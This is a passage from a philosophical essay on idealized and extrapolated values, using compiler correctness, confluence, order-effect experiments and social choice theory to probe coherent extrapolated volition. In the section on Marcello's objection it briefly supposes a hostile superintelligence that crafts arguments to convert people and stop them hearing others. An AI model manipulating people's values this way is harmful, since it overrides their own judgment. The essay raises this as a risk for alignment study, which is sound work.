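6. Ordinary practice doesn't justify the replacement either. People do try to imagine their options vividly before deciding. But Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover.

Enoch concludes that these theories have no good reason to idealize, but concedes that someone who thinks our ordinary understanding of value is confused, and proposes to replace it, is better able to justify idealizing. Sobel considers this a large concession, because several of the best-known defenders of idealization, including Railton and Lewis, present their theories this way.

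Sobel's main reply is that we idealize people to show them what their options are really like. He compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. We might vary the order of the flavors and have the person clean their palate between samples. We can do this without knowing which flavor will win or assuming that one deserves to. The procedure only has to show the person accurately what each flavor tastes like. Likewise, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have. Sobel says that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object".

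Sobel also rejects Enoch's starting point, that actual desires have the first claim to authority. A person can benefit from a food they have never tried, and we ask locals about restaurants without worrying that what we learn will make our desires alien to us. Enoch's starting point would give authority to every desire a person has, including those they would like to be rid of. Sobel doesn't think such desires connect people with what is good for them.

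Sobel's reply works only if people can accurately preview each option, which he admits may be a problem. For example, someone comparing all their possible first kisses could not, after experiencing several, experience another as a first kiss. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides overlook how much the roles of idealization can differ. He thinks theories based on a person's attitudes do require idealization, but not in the way most of their defenders suppose.

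In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen justifies correcting our attitudes without appealing to accuracy. He argues that acting on uncorrected attitudes causes trouble by our own standards, such as ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage, and that we learn to correct them to avoid this trouble. On his view, the best perspective for judging something is the one that most reliably prevents the relevant kind of trouble. For moral questions, he tentatively suggests the perspective of an informed, impartial and sympathetic observer, because people who share it can get along.

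Enoch's challenge creates a dilemma for extrapolation. If extrapolation only preserves Fred's values, it may seem unnecessary, but if it changes them, it isn't clear why he should accept the result.

But extrapolation can be useful even if it only preserves values, just as a compiler is useful because a processor can't run a program's source code. Fred's desire for a diamond can't guide him to the right box until somebody combines it with a fact about where the diamond is. Sobel's reply works well for extrapolations like this one, including the case of the woman and her sweetheart if she wanted happiness from the marriage.

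Changing someone's values is harder to justify. Fred may know exactly what it would be like to live in each of the three places and still have preferences that go in a circle. He may also know exactly what Steve's death would be like and still want it. Kauppinen's argument gives Fred a reason to get rid of the circle. If he will pay a little for each move he prefers, he could pay three times to go from the hill to the coast, then to the forest, and back to the hill. All three repairs would prevent this, so the argument gives him no reason to choose one over another.

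### Standards that people already hold

Perhaps a change has authority over Fred if it follows from standards he already accepts. According to Sobel, the philosopher Connie Rosati takes a similar view: what matters is what we would want under conditions we ourselves find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. Williams similarly justifies correcting people's beliefs by saying that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being well informed. Sobel disagrees with both Rosati and Williams.

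Such standards settle some cases. If Fred accepts that he shouldn't pay three times to end up where he started, he already has a reason of his own to give up one of his three preferences. If he also thinks that safety should never outweigh food, that settles which one to give up. He would then be correcting his preferences by rules he already accepts, as he might correct a sum.

But Fred's standards may conflict too. Suppose he thinks he should keep his strongest preferences, follow his parents' example and trust the preferences he has thought about longest. Each standard might favor a different repair, and choosing between standards can have much wider effects than choosing where to live. Yudkowsky observes that uncertainty about what kind of person to be can affect millions of other decisions. But a change in character can also make an undecided choice predictable. In his example, someone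 can't decide whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but if they were a nicer person they would predictably move to Australia.

It also isn't obvious why a standard should override an ordinary desire. Enoch similarly argues that two philosophers who avoid idealization but still favor some actual desires over others must justify their choices too. Donald Hubin favors desires for things as ends, and Robert Noggle favors desires that people identify with more strongly. If Fred wants to hate less and also wants to kill Steve, we can't assume that the desire about his own desires is the one that counts.

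A person can accept a change to their values without accepting the new value itself. Kauppinen imagines a case in which sincerely admiring a dictator would save a hundred dissidents. This is an excellent reason to want to admire the dictator, but it doesn't make him admirable. Fred might willingly take a drug that made him admire the dictator, and by his own standards he would be right to take it, but the drug wouldn't improve his judgment of dictators. If an extrapolation relies on Fred's approval, we have to check whether he approves of the new value as a guide to action or only of having it.

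Fred's existing standards can therefore justify some repairs, but not every repair that would make his values complete and consistent. When those standards don't settle how to repair a conflict or gap, somebody has to choose for him or leave the choice to him.

### Improving a concept without changing the subject

Philosophers also disagree about how far they can improve a concept before it becomes a different one. Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. In one of his examples, people used to count whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it let them state more general truths about animals. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. He didn't require close similarity, so an explication can succeed without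 preserving meaning in the compiler's sense.

P. F. Strawson objected that this changes the subject. If someone is puzzled by an everyday concept, giving them a scientific concept instead doesn't answer their question. Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred jobs, while an exact concept is like a special tool that does one job better. This reply is convincing if we know what the job is, and zoologists could explain what their new concept was for. But we need a goal to say that one set of values does a better job than another, and choosing the goal already involves a value. If the goal is Fred's, he needs to have it before the repair, and if it is someone else's, Strawson's objection applies.

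Herman Cappelen argues that people can keep talking about the same topic while the meanings of their words change, because topics are broader than exact meanings. For example, opponents and supporters of same-sex marriage were arguing about marriage, although they disagreed about which couples the word should cover. To judge whether the topic has stayed the same, Cappelen relies on how people ordinarily report what others say, not on a precise rule.

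Applied to values, this would let Fred revise his idea of fairness and still be concerned with fairness. But it would also let him reverse that idea. Someone who thinks cruelty is good and someone who thinks it is bad disagree because they are discussing the same topic. Keeping the topic the same therefore rules out the potted plant, but Fred could still end up with the opposite of everything he believes.

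Amie Thomasson puts more weight on what a concept does for the people who use it. A revised concept can reasonably keep the old name if it still serves the old function. This works well for concepts with a definite use, such as "poisonous", which helps people avoid being harmed by what they eat. A chemist can change which mushrooms the word covers without defeating that purpose. It's harder to find a suitable function for someone's values as a whole. If their function is to guide action, the reverse of Fred's values would serve it as well as his own. If it is to get Fred what matters to him, we first have to know what that is.

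### Making values systematic

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process he calls value systematization, which fills gaps and removes conflicts at the same time. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. For example, someone who cares about kindness to friends, fairness at work and relief for the poor may come to think that these all matter because they make people's lives go better.

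Ngo thinks that agents do this partly because they value simplicity and partly because they want their preferences to cover new situations. He points out that moral rules often conflict. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. They may also think it makes no moral difference whether they use a lever or their hands. To turn these judgments into a system, they have to reject one of them or find another difference between the cases. As with Fred's three places, the result depends on which repair they choose.

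One of Ngo's critics doubts that agents need to systematize values that are already clear. Someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, for example, gets no reason to want anything else from learning how the rest of the machine works. Ngo answers that the person may come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, and be happy to replace the old gear with a copy. The critic says the person has then discovered what they valued all along, but Ngo says they may have switched from valuing the physical gear to valuing its function, without having been mistaken before.

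While the original gear is in place, the two values always agree, so we can't tell from the person's past choices which one they held. The new value refines the old one if the person had no view about replacements, but not if they specifically wanted the original gear, as people do with a wedding ring. Someone who insists on simplicity may still choose to value the gear's function, because it is easier to define than the identity of an object that gradually wears away.

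Simplicity can therefore override what a person values. Suppose one principle fits nine of Fred's ten firmest moral judgments, and a more complicated one fits all ten. The first is a better system, but it overturns a judgment that Fred would have kept if he cared less about simplicity. Carnap made simplicity the least important of his four requirements. A good reason to do the same with values is that, as Ngo's critic observes, having no values at all would be simplest.

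Julia Markovits argues that immoral action is necessarily incoherent, and she regards ends that don't fit into a wider system as arbitrary. If she is right, even a complete egoist who removed every conflict from his values would arrive at morality, and Fred would spare Steve if he reasoned well enough, no matter what he wanted at first. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) disputes her argument. People often love a particular place or person without a principle that explains why, and that isn't a contradiction. If Fred loves the hill where he grew up more than an identical hill nearby, a principle that treated the two alike would take away something he values without removing any conflict.

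## The order of reflection and the build-up of small changes

Fred might repair one conflict in his values and approve of the result. The extrapolation Yudkowsky imagines would involve thousands of such repairs and years of learning and argument. CompCert's passes can safely run one after another because each preserves meaning exactly, and its developers choose their order. Each of Fred's changes of mind may preserve his values only roughly, and he could hear the same arguments in many different orders.

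### A hundred small steps

Suppose we list 100 offenses from the most serious to the least, starting with the murder of someone's child and ending with a forgotten greeting. We ask Fred whether each would justify killing the offender. At first he says no to all 100. Then someone persuades him to make an exception for the first. The second offense is hardly less serious, so he changes that verdict too, and he repeats this reasoning down the list. After 100 steps he thinks it would be justified to kill a neighbor who forgot to greet him.

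Let d(v, w) be the share of the 100 questions that value-states v and w answer differently. The distance between the two ends of a chain can't exceed the sum of its steps:

d(v₀, vₙ) ≤ d(v₀, v₁) + d(v₁, v₂) + … + d(vₙ₋₁, vₙ)

If no step changes more than 1% of the verdicts, this guarantees only that 100 steps change no more than 100% of them. Fred's slide reaches that limit because every step changes a new verdict in the same direction. If each step reversed a verdict picked at random, some later steps would undo earlier ones:

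| Steps | Verdicts changed in Fred's slide | Average if each step is random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 50% | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 43% |

The random figure after n steps is (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2. As n grows, it approaches 50%, the difference we would expect if Fred's final answers were unrelated to his original ones.

Fred approves of each change to his values, because his values before and after it agree on 99 questions and he finds the argument about the other one convincing. But the original Fred would be appalled by the final one. Toby Ord raised this possibility with Yudkowsky in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Suppose a person with one set of values would approve of changing to a second set, and once they held the second would approve of changing to a third, but would not have approved of the third when they held the first. Ord asked whether two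 good changes had made a bad one. Yudkowsky answered that this is progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization.

He may be right about the Greeks. But Fred's slide into killing has the same structure, so something other than the structure has to distinguish progress from decay. The slide also passes the earlier test, which requires only a chain of endorsed steps and so gives the original Fred very little protection. Requiring his approval of the final result would protect him, but it would also rule out any improvement he can't yet appreciate.

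One compromise is to limit the total distance from the starting point, say to 10 verdicts. But if Fred began with 11 mistaken verdicts, he could never correct them all. Another is to forbid every step from changing particular verdicts, such as Fred's verdict on the forgotten greeting, so that no number of steps can change them. He could still come to approve of killing for the 99th offense on the list, so whoever chose the protected verdicts would have to choose well.

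Each step also carries a small risk of error, regardless of how much it changes. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% confident in the whole chain, we would need about 99.99% confidence in each step.

### Confluence

To work out (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), we can simplify either bracket first. Either way we reach 3 × 7 and then 21. Computer scientists call a system of rewriting rules confluent if any two paths from the same expression can be continued until they reach a common expression. In a confluent system, no expression can have two different end points.

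Checking every path directly is usually impractical. In 1942 M. H. A. Newman proved that two simpler conditions are enough to guarantee that all paths from the same starting point end at the same result. One is termination, which means that no sequence of steps goes on forever. The other is local confluence, which means that whenever two different single steps are possible, further steps can lead from both results to a common one.

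A simple example uses strings of the letters a and b, with one rule that replaces "ba" with "ab". Each step removes one pair in which a b comes before an a, so the process terminates. The string "bbaa" has four such pairs, so it takes four steps. If "ba" appears in two places, they can't overlap, so making the two replacements in either order gives the same string. Newman's lemma then implies that every string has a single end point, which for "bbaa" is "aabb".

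The lemma has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that some expression has two end points.

1. If one of the expressions we can reach from it in a single step also has two end points, move to that one, and keep going. By termination this has to stop, at an expression x that has two end points, p and q, although everything one step away from x has only one.
2. The path from x to p starts with a step to some y, and the path to q starts with a step to some z.
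3. By local confluence, y and z both lead to some expression w. By termination, w leads to an end point r.
4. Since y leads to both p and r but has only one end point, p = r. In the same way, q = r. So p and q were the same after all.

Unless reflection is sure to terminate, harmless forks don't guarantee a single outcome. Suppose Fred is leaning toward accounting. He can commit to it or start leaning toward skydiving. If he leans toward skydiving, he can commit to that or go back to leaning toward accounting. Each fork is harmless by itself, because if Fred changes which way he leans, he can still change back and make the commitment he passed up. Yet he may end up in either career, or waver forever.

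### When one argument shuts out another

Local confluence can fail even if reflection is certain to stop. Let P be the argument that people owe most to their families and neighbors, because such ties make a life worth living. Let Q be the argument that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs. If Fred hears P first and accepts it, Q strikes him as cold. If he hears Q first and accepts it, P sounds like an excuse for selfishness. The two orders leave him with different values, and repeating the argument he rejected won't make those values converge.

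In 1970, Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a method that repairs rewriting systems with this defect by adding a rule that turns one of the two results into the other. The method is normally used in algebra, where the two results are already equal and the direction of the new rule is a matter of convenience, but for Fred the direction would decide how much strangers count.

Newman's approach would still save a great deal of work if we could examine Fred's reactions. He could hear twenty arguments in about 2.4 quintillion orders. If hearing any two of them in either order always left him with the same values, whichever of the others he had already heard, then his final values would not depend on the order. Checking this would take about 50 million comparisons. Testing only the 190 pairs on Fred as he is today would not be enough, because the order of two arguments might not matter now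 but might matter after he has heard a third.

This calculation assumes that he hears each argument once. People return to old arguments and invent new ones, so it isn't obvious that their reflection has an end point. CompCert's proofs use a number that decreases whenever the source program takes a step and the target program doesn't. Nobody has found a similar quantity that must decrease as a person reflects.

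### Marcello's objection

*The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes present values as an approximation to the ideal morality that people would have if they heard all the arguments, as far as that extrapolation is coherent. Marcello, a commenter, saw no reason to expect it to be coherent, even for one person. He wrote that human values are "god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic". God-shatter is Yudkowsky's term for the many separate desires that evolution left in people. Peano arithmetic is a set of axioms for the whole numbers, whose consequences don't depend on the order in which anyone proves them.

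Marcello suspected "nasty butterfly effects", in which the order you heard the arguments or your mood at the time could influence which arguments you came to trust. He added that parts of the brain sometimes settle a moral dilemma by competing. If the winner depends on whether you have just had a cup of coffee, you can't learn what you should conclude by observing which part wins in your actual brain. An accurate prediction of your reflection would reproduce the coffee's effect, and correcting for it would require a moral judgment about which part should have won.

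He then asked what to do if there is more than one basin of attraction, or none. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process settles in the same place. In rewriting terms, several basins within one person's reach would mean that reflection is not confluent, and having none would mean it never settles.

Wei Dai agreed with Marcello and asked what fraction of all possible computations give the same answer regardless of the order of their inputs. That fraction may be tiny, but people are not a random sample of computations. In a separate argument that doesn't depend on this fraction, he imagined a hostile superintelligence crafting an argument that would convert you to some morality and make you stop listening to any other. If it could do this, and could convert someone else to a different morality in the same way, then a person's values could stop changing without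 being the right ones, and their stability would not be evidence that they are right.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this in the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, where he wrote that different orders of reflection might send people into "distinct attractors". He thought people could usually ignore the problem, since any human who tells them a true fact relevant to their morality is helping them. But an AI could search an enormous number of sequences of arguments and might find some with very strange effects.

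### One adviser and many lives

Order also matters for theories that define a person's good as what a fully informed adviser would want for them. Such an adviser has to know what each possible life would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how a single adviser could learn this. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society has to offer. An adviser who has already lived outside the community can't experience that life as its members do.

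The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. The order of the lives then wouldn't affect how the adviser experiences each one. But to compare them, the adviser would still have to weigh memories formed from very different outlooks, and Sobel doubts that anyone in that state would be a reliable judge.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that appreciating a life takes a certain character as well as information. A person with a hermit's temperament may see what is good about solitude but be unable to feel the appeal of a crowded household. An adviser who could appreciate every life might have to be so unlike the original person that the advice would lose its authority. This objection would hold even if the adviser reached the same verdict whatever the order of reflection.

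In his 2021 essay on idealized values, Joe Carlsmith points out that besides the order of reflection, someone has to choose how much intelligence to add, how long the reflection lasts, who takes part and which changes count as corruption. Different choices may produce idealized selves who disagree, and Carlsmith doubts that anything about the original person always determines which of them is the real authority. Letting an idealized self choose the procedure only raises the question of which idealized self should choose. He suggests that we can still learn from these selves by treating them as advisers whose views we have to weigh.

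William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are similarly cautious in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether reflection would lead most people to the correct moral views and motivate them to act accordingly. If there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes, they see little reason to expect different lines of reflection to converge. If there are such facts, people might still fail to find them or care about them. They ask about whole societies, but their first argument applies equally to two possible futures of Fred.

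### Experiments on order

Psychologists can test a small part of this by giving people the same moral problems in different orders. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman did so in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), with more than 300 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, about 750 academics from other fields and almost 1,400 non-academics. The problems came in pairs, one of which was a version of the trolley cases with the lever and the push. People who judged the push first tended to judge pulling the lever more harshly than people who judged the lever first.

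Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else. At the end, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The order of the earlier cases influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed. This is more troubling for extrapolation than a shift in one verdict, because a principle adopted by accident can shape many later verdicts.

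In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

The follow-up also used a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's original 1981 experiment, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Only 22% chose the same certain option when it was described as 400 people dying. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the wording swayed philosophers no less than it swayed other academics.

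Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five well-known biases on expert ethicists and laypeople in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). The ethicists showed some of the biases but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. The study tests expertise more broadly than a replication of the order experiments would, and its results are somewhat more favorable to training.

These experiments show that the order in which people consider cases can change their moral judgments. They don't show that the differences would survive years of argument, because the experiments lasted only minutes. A philosopher who judged pulling the lever harshly might, by the end of the year, have reached the same considered view as a colleague who saw the cases in the other order. But the finding about delay counts against the idea that brief reflection is enough to remove the differences, and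 we have no experiment on anything like the reflection that extrapolation requires.

### Acting only on agreement

Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that a friendly AI should act where coherence exists and not where it doesn't. In the other discussion, he described how this might work. The AI would go through all the orders, superpose the results and look at how far they agree, without trying to find one best path.

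Suppose Fred can hear P, Q and a third argument, R, that hatred distorts people's judgment of others. R always persuades him to spare Steve. He can hear the arguments in six orders, and P comes before Q in three of them. All six orders lead him to spare Steve, but only three lead him to favor his neighbors over strangers. The AI would protect Steve and leave the question about strangers alone.

If the AI tries many orders of reflection, it will probably have to accept less than complete agreement among them. If each of 1,000 orders had an independent 1% chance of giving an odd answer to a question, all of them would agree on fewer than one question in 20,000. Real orders would share many of their errors, so complete agreement could be much more common than that. Yudkowsky's measure of spread allows for degrees of uncertainty but doesn't set a limit on how much is acceptable.

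Dai objected that someone who doesn't expect coherence should build something else, or at least plan for the AI stopping without any output. Another commenter on *The Meaning of Right* asked whether not acting is a meaningful option for a "singleton", an agent powerful enough to control the whole world. If such an AI could easily prevent a famine, leaving people alone would also determine what happened to them.

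Agreement between different orders of reflection may also be worthless. Dai pointed out that human minds weren't designed to hear all possible moral arguments, so the shared conclusions might be accidental, and horrifying to us now. His example was voluntary human extinction. Yudkowsky suggested that most people wouldn't want to become paperclips. Dai replied that this was because they hadn't yet heard the argument that would make them want to.

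A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* questioned which changes an extrapolation should include, asking whether a blow from an iron rod counts as an argument and whether lying dead and slowly decaying is coherent. Death is a stable end point that blows can reach in any order. An extrapolation that led there would be confluent and would still fail, for the same reason as the potted plant. Confluence guarantees a single answer, but that answer can lose all connection with Fred's original values.

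### Drawing one result at random

About ten years later, another commenter on *The Meaning of Right* accepted that extrapolation would be chaotic and proposed living with it. In the commenter's example, 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano live together in comfort, without dying, and discuss what an AI should do with the universe. When a large supermajority agrees on a plan, the AI carries it out. Slightly different versions of this arrangement might lead to very different plans. The commenter would still consider it a pretty good outcome if a random draw from all such procedures determined the future, though accepting many outcomes doesn't mean accepting every outcome, such as a universe full of paperclips.

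This gives up uniqueness, but the compiler comparison doesn't require it. In Blazy's example of f() + g(), a compiler may call the two functions in either order. If Fred's values permit every result that the class of procedures can produce, a random draw is a refinement in the same sense.

The condition is hard to establish because we need an account of what Fred's values permit that doesn't depend on what the procedures produce, and every procedure in the class has to stay within that account. Refinement allows no exceptions, so if one procedure in a thousand goes outside that account, the method as a whole isn't a refinement, even though a draw has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable.

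The draw also must not be rigged, because somebody who could run the procedures in advance and pick a favorite would be choosing Fred's values for him, even if each result were acceptable by itself. Another commenter suggested weighting each basin by the proportion of starting points and orders that lead to it. This would give rare results little influence, but the proportions depend on how we count. If we add 50 slightly different versions of P to the list of arguments, Fred will nearly always hear one of them before he hears Q.

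Neither proposal deals with reflection that never settles. The commenter who proposed the draw agreed that it would be bad if most of the procedures kept deferring and delegating forever, but offered no solution. We could discard any procedure that hadn't finished and draw again, but a debate that will never end may look just like one that needs another century. A deadline would force an answer, but if the copies were still changing their minds, that answer would depend on when the deadline fell.

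## Combining the values of many people

Even if Fred's reflection settles and the result preserves the meaning of his values, coherent extrapolated volition must still combine that result with everyone else's. A compiler has no comparable step, because it translates a single source program.

Suppose Fred and Steve live in a village that can afford a well or a bridge, but not both. If Fred's values permit only the well and Steve's permit only the bridge, no decision can refine both, just as no compiled program can refine two source programs that have no behavior in common. One of them has to lose, and even an extrapolation that perfectly preserves each man's values doesn't determine which.

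### Adding utilities

An obvious approach is to add up what each option is worth to each person. Fred gives the well a utility of 1 and the bridge 0. Steve gives the well 0 and the bridge 0.6. The totals are 1 for the well and 0.6 for the bridge, so the village should dig the well.

If we multiply Steve's utilities by ten, his preferences stay the same, because a utility function is unique only up to its scale and zero point. But the bridge now has a total of 6, so the village should build it. If the meaning of Steve's values is his utility function up to scale and zero point, both versions of his utilities have the same meaning, and a rule that combines meanings has to treat them alike. Addition doesn't treat them alike, because its result depends on the scale chosen for each person's utilities.

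We could fix the scales by giving each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The well and the bridge then tie, with a total of 1 each. But suppose we add a third option, a dam. Fred gives it 0, the same as the bridge, and Steve gives it −0.6 on his original scale. Rescaling Steve's utilities gives the dam 0, the well 0.5 and the bridge 1. The totals are now 1.5 for the well, 1 for the bridge and 0 for the dam. Adding the dam makes the well win, although neither man wants the dam or has changed his mind about the well or the bridge.

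Ignoring utilities and counting votes causes a different problem. Suppose three people rank the places where they might live:

- Fred prefers the hill to the forest and the forest to the coast.
- Steve prefers the forest to the coast and the coast to the hill.
- Lonnie prefers the coast to the hill and the hill to the forest.

The group prefers the hill to the forest, the forest to the coast, and the coast to the hill, each by two votes to one. Each person is consistent, but together they have the same circular preferences that Fred had when he chose by food and safety.

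Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. His theorem covers rules that turn any combination of complete rankings of three or more options into one complete, consistent ranking. Arrow set two conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must prefer x to y. And the group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two, which rules out effects like the dam's. The only rules that satisfy both make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Amartya Sen later showed that this remains true even if the rule can also use people's utilities, as long as it ignores their scales and zero points.

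### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a more encouraging result by considering a single group of people with fixed preferences. In a common modern version, his theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of gambles, from worse to better, does too.
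3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives this result with little mathematics, assuming that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another.

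Suppose Fred and Steve each rate outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). On the overall scale, 0 means that both get their worst outcome and 1 means that both get their best. Let w be the overall utility when Fred gets his best outcome and Steve gets his worst, and let v be the overall utility of the reverse. We want to find x, the overall utility when Fred gets something he values at a and Steve gets something he values at s.

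1. Fred's thing is as good for him as a gamble with probability a of his best outcome and otherwise his worst. If Steve gets his worst outcome either way, the third condition makes the two equally good overall. So giving Fred his thing and Steve his worst outcome has overall utility aw.
2. By the same reasoning, giving Steve his thing and Fred his worst outcome has overall utility sv.
3. Compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives both men their things and tails gives both their worst outcomes. In the second, heads gives only Fred his thing and tails gives only Steve his. Each man has a 50% chance of getting his thing in both cases, so the two flips are equally good overall.
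4. The first flip has an overall utility of 0.5x and the second 0.5aw + 0.5sv. Therefore x = aw + sv.

The weights w and v add up to 1, but the theorem doesn't determine their ratio. With only two options, the well gives Fred his best outcome and Steve his worst, so the well's overall utility is w and the bridge's is v. The well is better if w is greater than v, which is what the villagers were arguing about. Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that without a way to compare people's utilities, their plain sum is "not even well-defined".

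Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that two assumptions would settle the weights. The first is that we can compare people's levels of well-being, and the second is that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Everyone then has the same utility function of well-being, and each person counts equally. But this requires knowing when Fred is as well off as Steve, which we can't learn from their preferences. Harsanyi thought that anyone who chooses rationally and impartially must act as if they compared people's utilities. This may be true, but many comparisons would fit the theorem.

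The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI carrying out coherent extrapolated volition should maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other rule risks choices that are worse for everyone. In an example from the comments, two people value three options at 0 and 4, 1 and 1, and 4 and 0. An AI is equally likely to face a choice between the first two options or between the last two. If it tries to make the worse-off person as well off as possible, it picks the middle option both times, and each person gets 1. If it maximizes the sum, it picks the first option or the last, whichever is available, and each person gets 2 on average.

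Other commenters object to the second condition. One imagines a person who wants the universe turned into paperclips and another who wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Guaranteeing either outcome would leave the other person worse off than fighting, but a coin flip would give each a 50% chance. An AI that wants to leave neither person worse off than if it didn't exist should therefore prefer the coin flip to both certain outcomes. An AI that maximizes expected utility can't have this preference, because a gamble can't have a higher expected utility than its best outcome. The two people could solve this by flipping the coin first and then building an AI with the winner's aim, but the commenter points out that they would have to find the compromise themselves, and the AI would represent only one of them.

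### Merging two versions of a program

Programmers face a similar problem when two of them edit separate copies of the same program and want to combine their changes. Horwitz, Prins and Reps (1989), in *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*, developed a method that guarantees how the combined program will behave. They start with the original, which they call Base, and two edited versions, A and B. Suppose Base has four lines:

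1. `rate := 2`
2. `hours := 6`
3. `pay := rate * hours`
4. `free := 24 - hours`

The editor of version A raises the rate to 5. The editor of version B decides that sleep shouldn't count as free time and changes the last line to `free := 16 - hours`.

For each line, the method finds its slice, meaning all the lines that can affect its result. The slice for `pay` contains the first three lines. It differs between Base and A, so the method treats `pay` as changed in A, although nobody edited the third line. The rate has changed in A too, and `free` has changed in B. The slice for `hours` is the same in all three versions.

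The method then combines the slices for everything that A changed, everything that B changed and everything that stayed the same. Finally, it checks that each changed line still has the slice it had in the version that changed it, and that the combined slices form a program. Here they do:

| Final value | Base | A | B | Merged program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rate` | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| `hours` | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
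| `pay` | 12 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| `free` | 18 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

Horwitz and colleagues state a theorem about any merge that passes these checks. If Base, A and B all finish from a given starting state, the merged program does too. If a variable's final value in A differs from its final value in Base, the merged program gives it A's value, and the same holds for B. If the variable ends with the same value in all three, it has that value in the merged program too.

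Suppose the second editor had instead changed `hours` to 7. Pay would be 12 in Base, 30 in the first editor's version and 14 in the second's. A line-by-line text merge would keep both edits because they are on different lines, and pay would be 5 × 7 = 35, which neither editor's program computes. Horwitz and colleagues call this interference, and their method reports it instead of producing a merged program.

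No algorithm can always tell whether an edit changes a program's behavior, so the method is conservative and sometimes reports interference where there is none. If one editor rewrites the third line as `hours * rate` and the other adds a line that computes tax from `pay`, the method reports a conflict, even though the value of `pay` is the same. *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations* (Yang, Horwitz and Reps) describes a later method that can accept such changes. A method for merging values would need similar flexibility, because people often support the same thing for different reasons.

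### Acting where wishes cohere

Yudkowsky's 2004 rule that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere has a similar purpose to Horwitz and colleagues' rule for merging programs. Both are meant to find changes that can be made without overriding anyone, and neither resolves disagreements by compromise. The parallel is exploratory, because Yudkowsky doesn't mention program merging and Horwitz and colleagues write only about programs.

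Program merging and Yudkowsky's notion of coherence differ in how they treat a change that only one person wants. A merged program includes a change that only one editor made, as long as it doesn't interfere with the other editor's changes. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. So one person's wish would rarely be enough for the AI to act on, even if nobody else cared.

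Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. In his proposal, the AI needs less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one, and the narrower the range to avoid, the less agreement it needs. A minority might therefore be able to stop the AI from building a particular kind of city but not get it to build the kind they want. Program merging has no such asymmetry, since deleting a line and adding one are both changes. Yudkowsky's asymmetry makes sense if mistaken action is harder to undo than mistaken restraint, but it requires a way to measure how narrow a range of futures is, which he doesn't give.

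The two rules also handle conflict differently. A single case of interference stops the whole merge, but under Arbital's later account of coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would leave only the disputed matters alone. For example, if people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and take no action on toppings.

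Unlike a merge, coherence also depends on how strongly people feel. Arbital expects that a small group who strongly oppose hurting animals could prevail over a majority who would gain little from hurting them. This seems reasonable, but it brings back the problem of the well and the bridge. We need a common scale to say that the minority cares more than the majority, and each person's preferences don't provide one.

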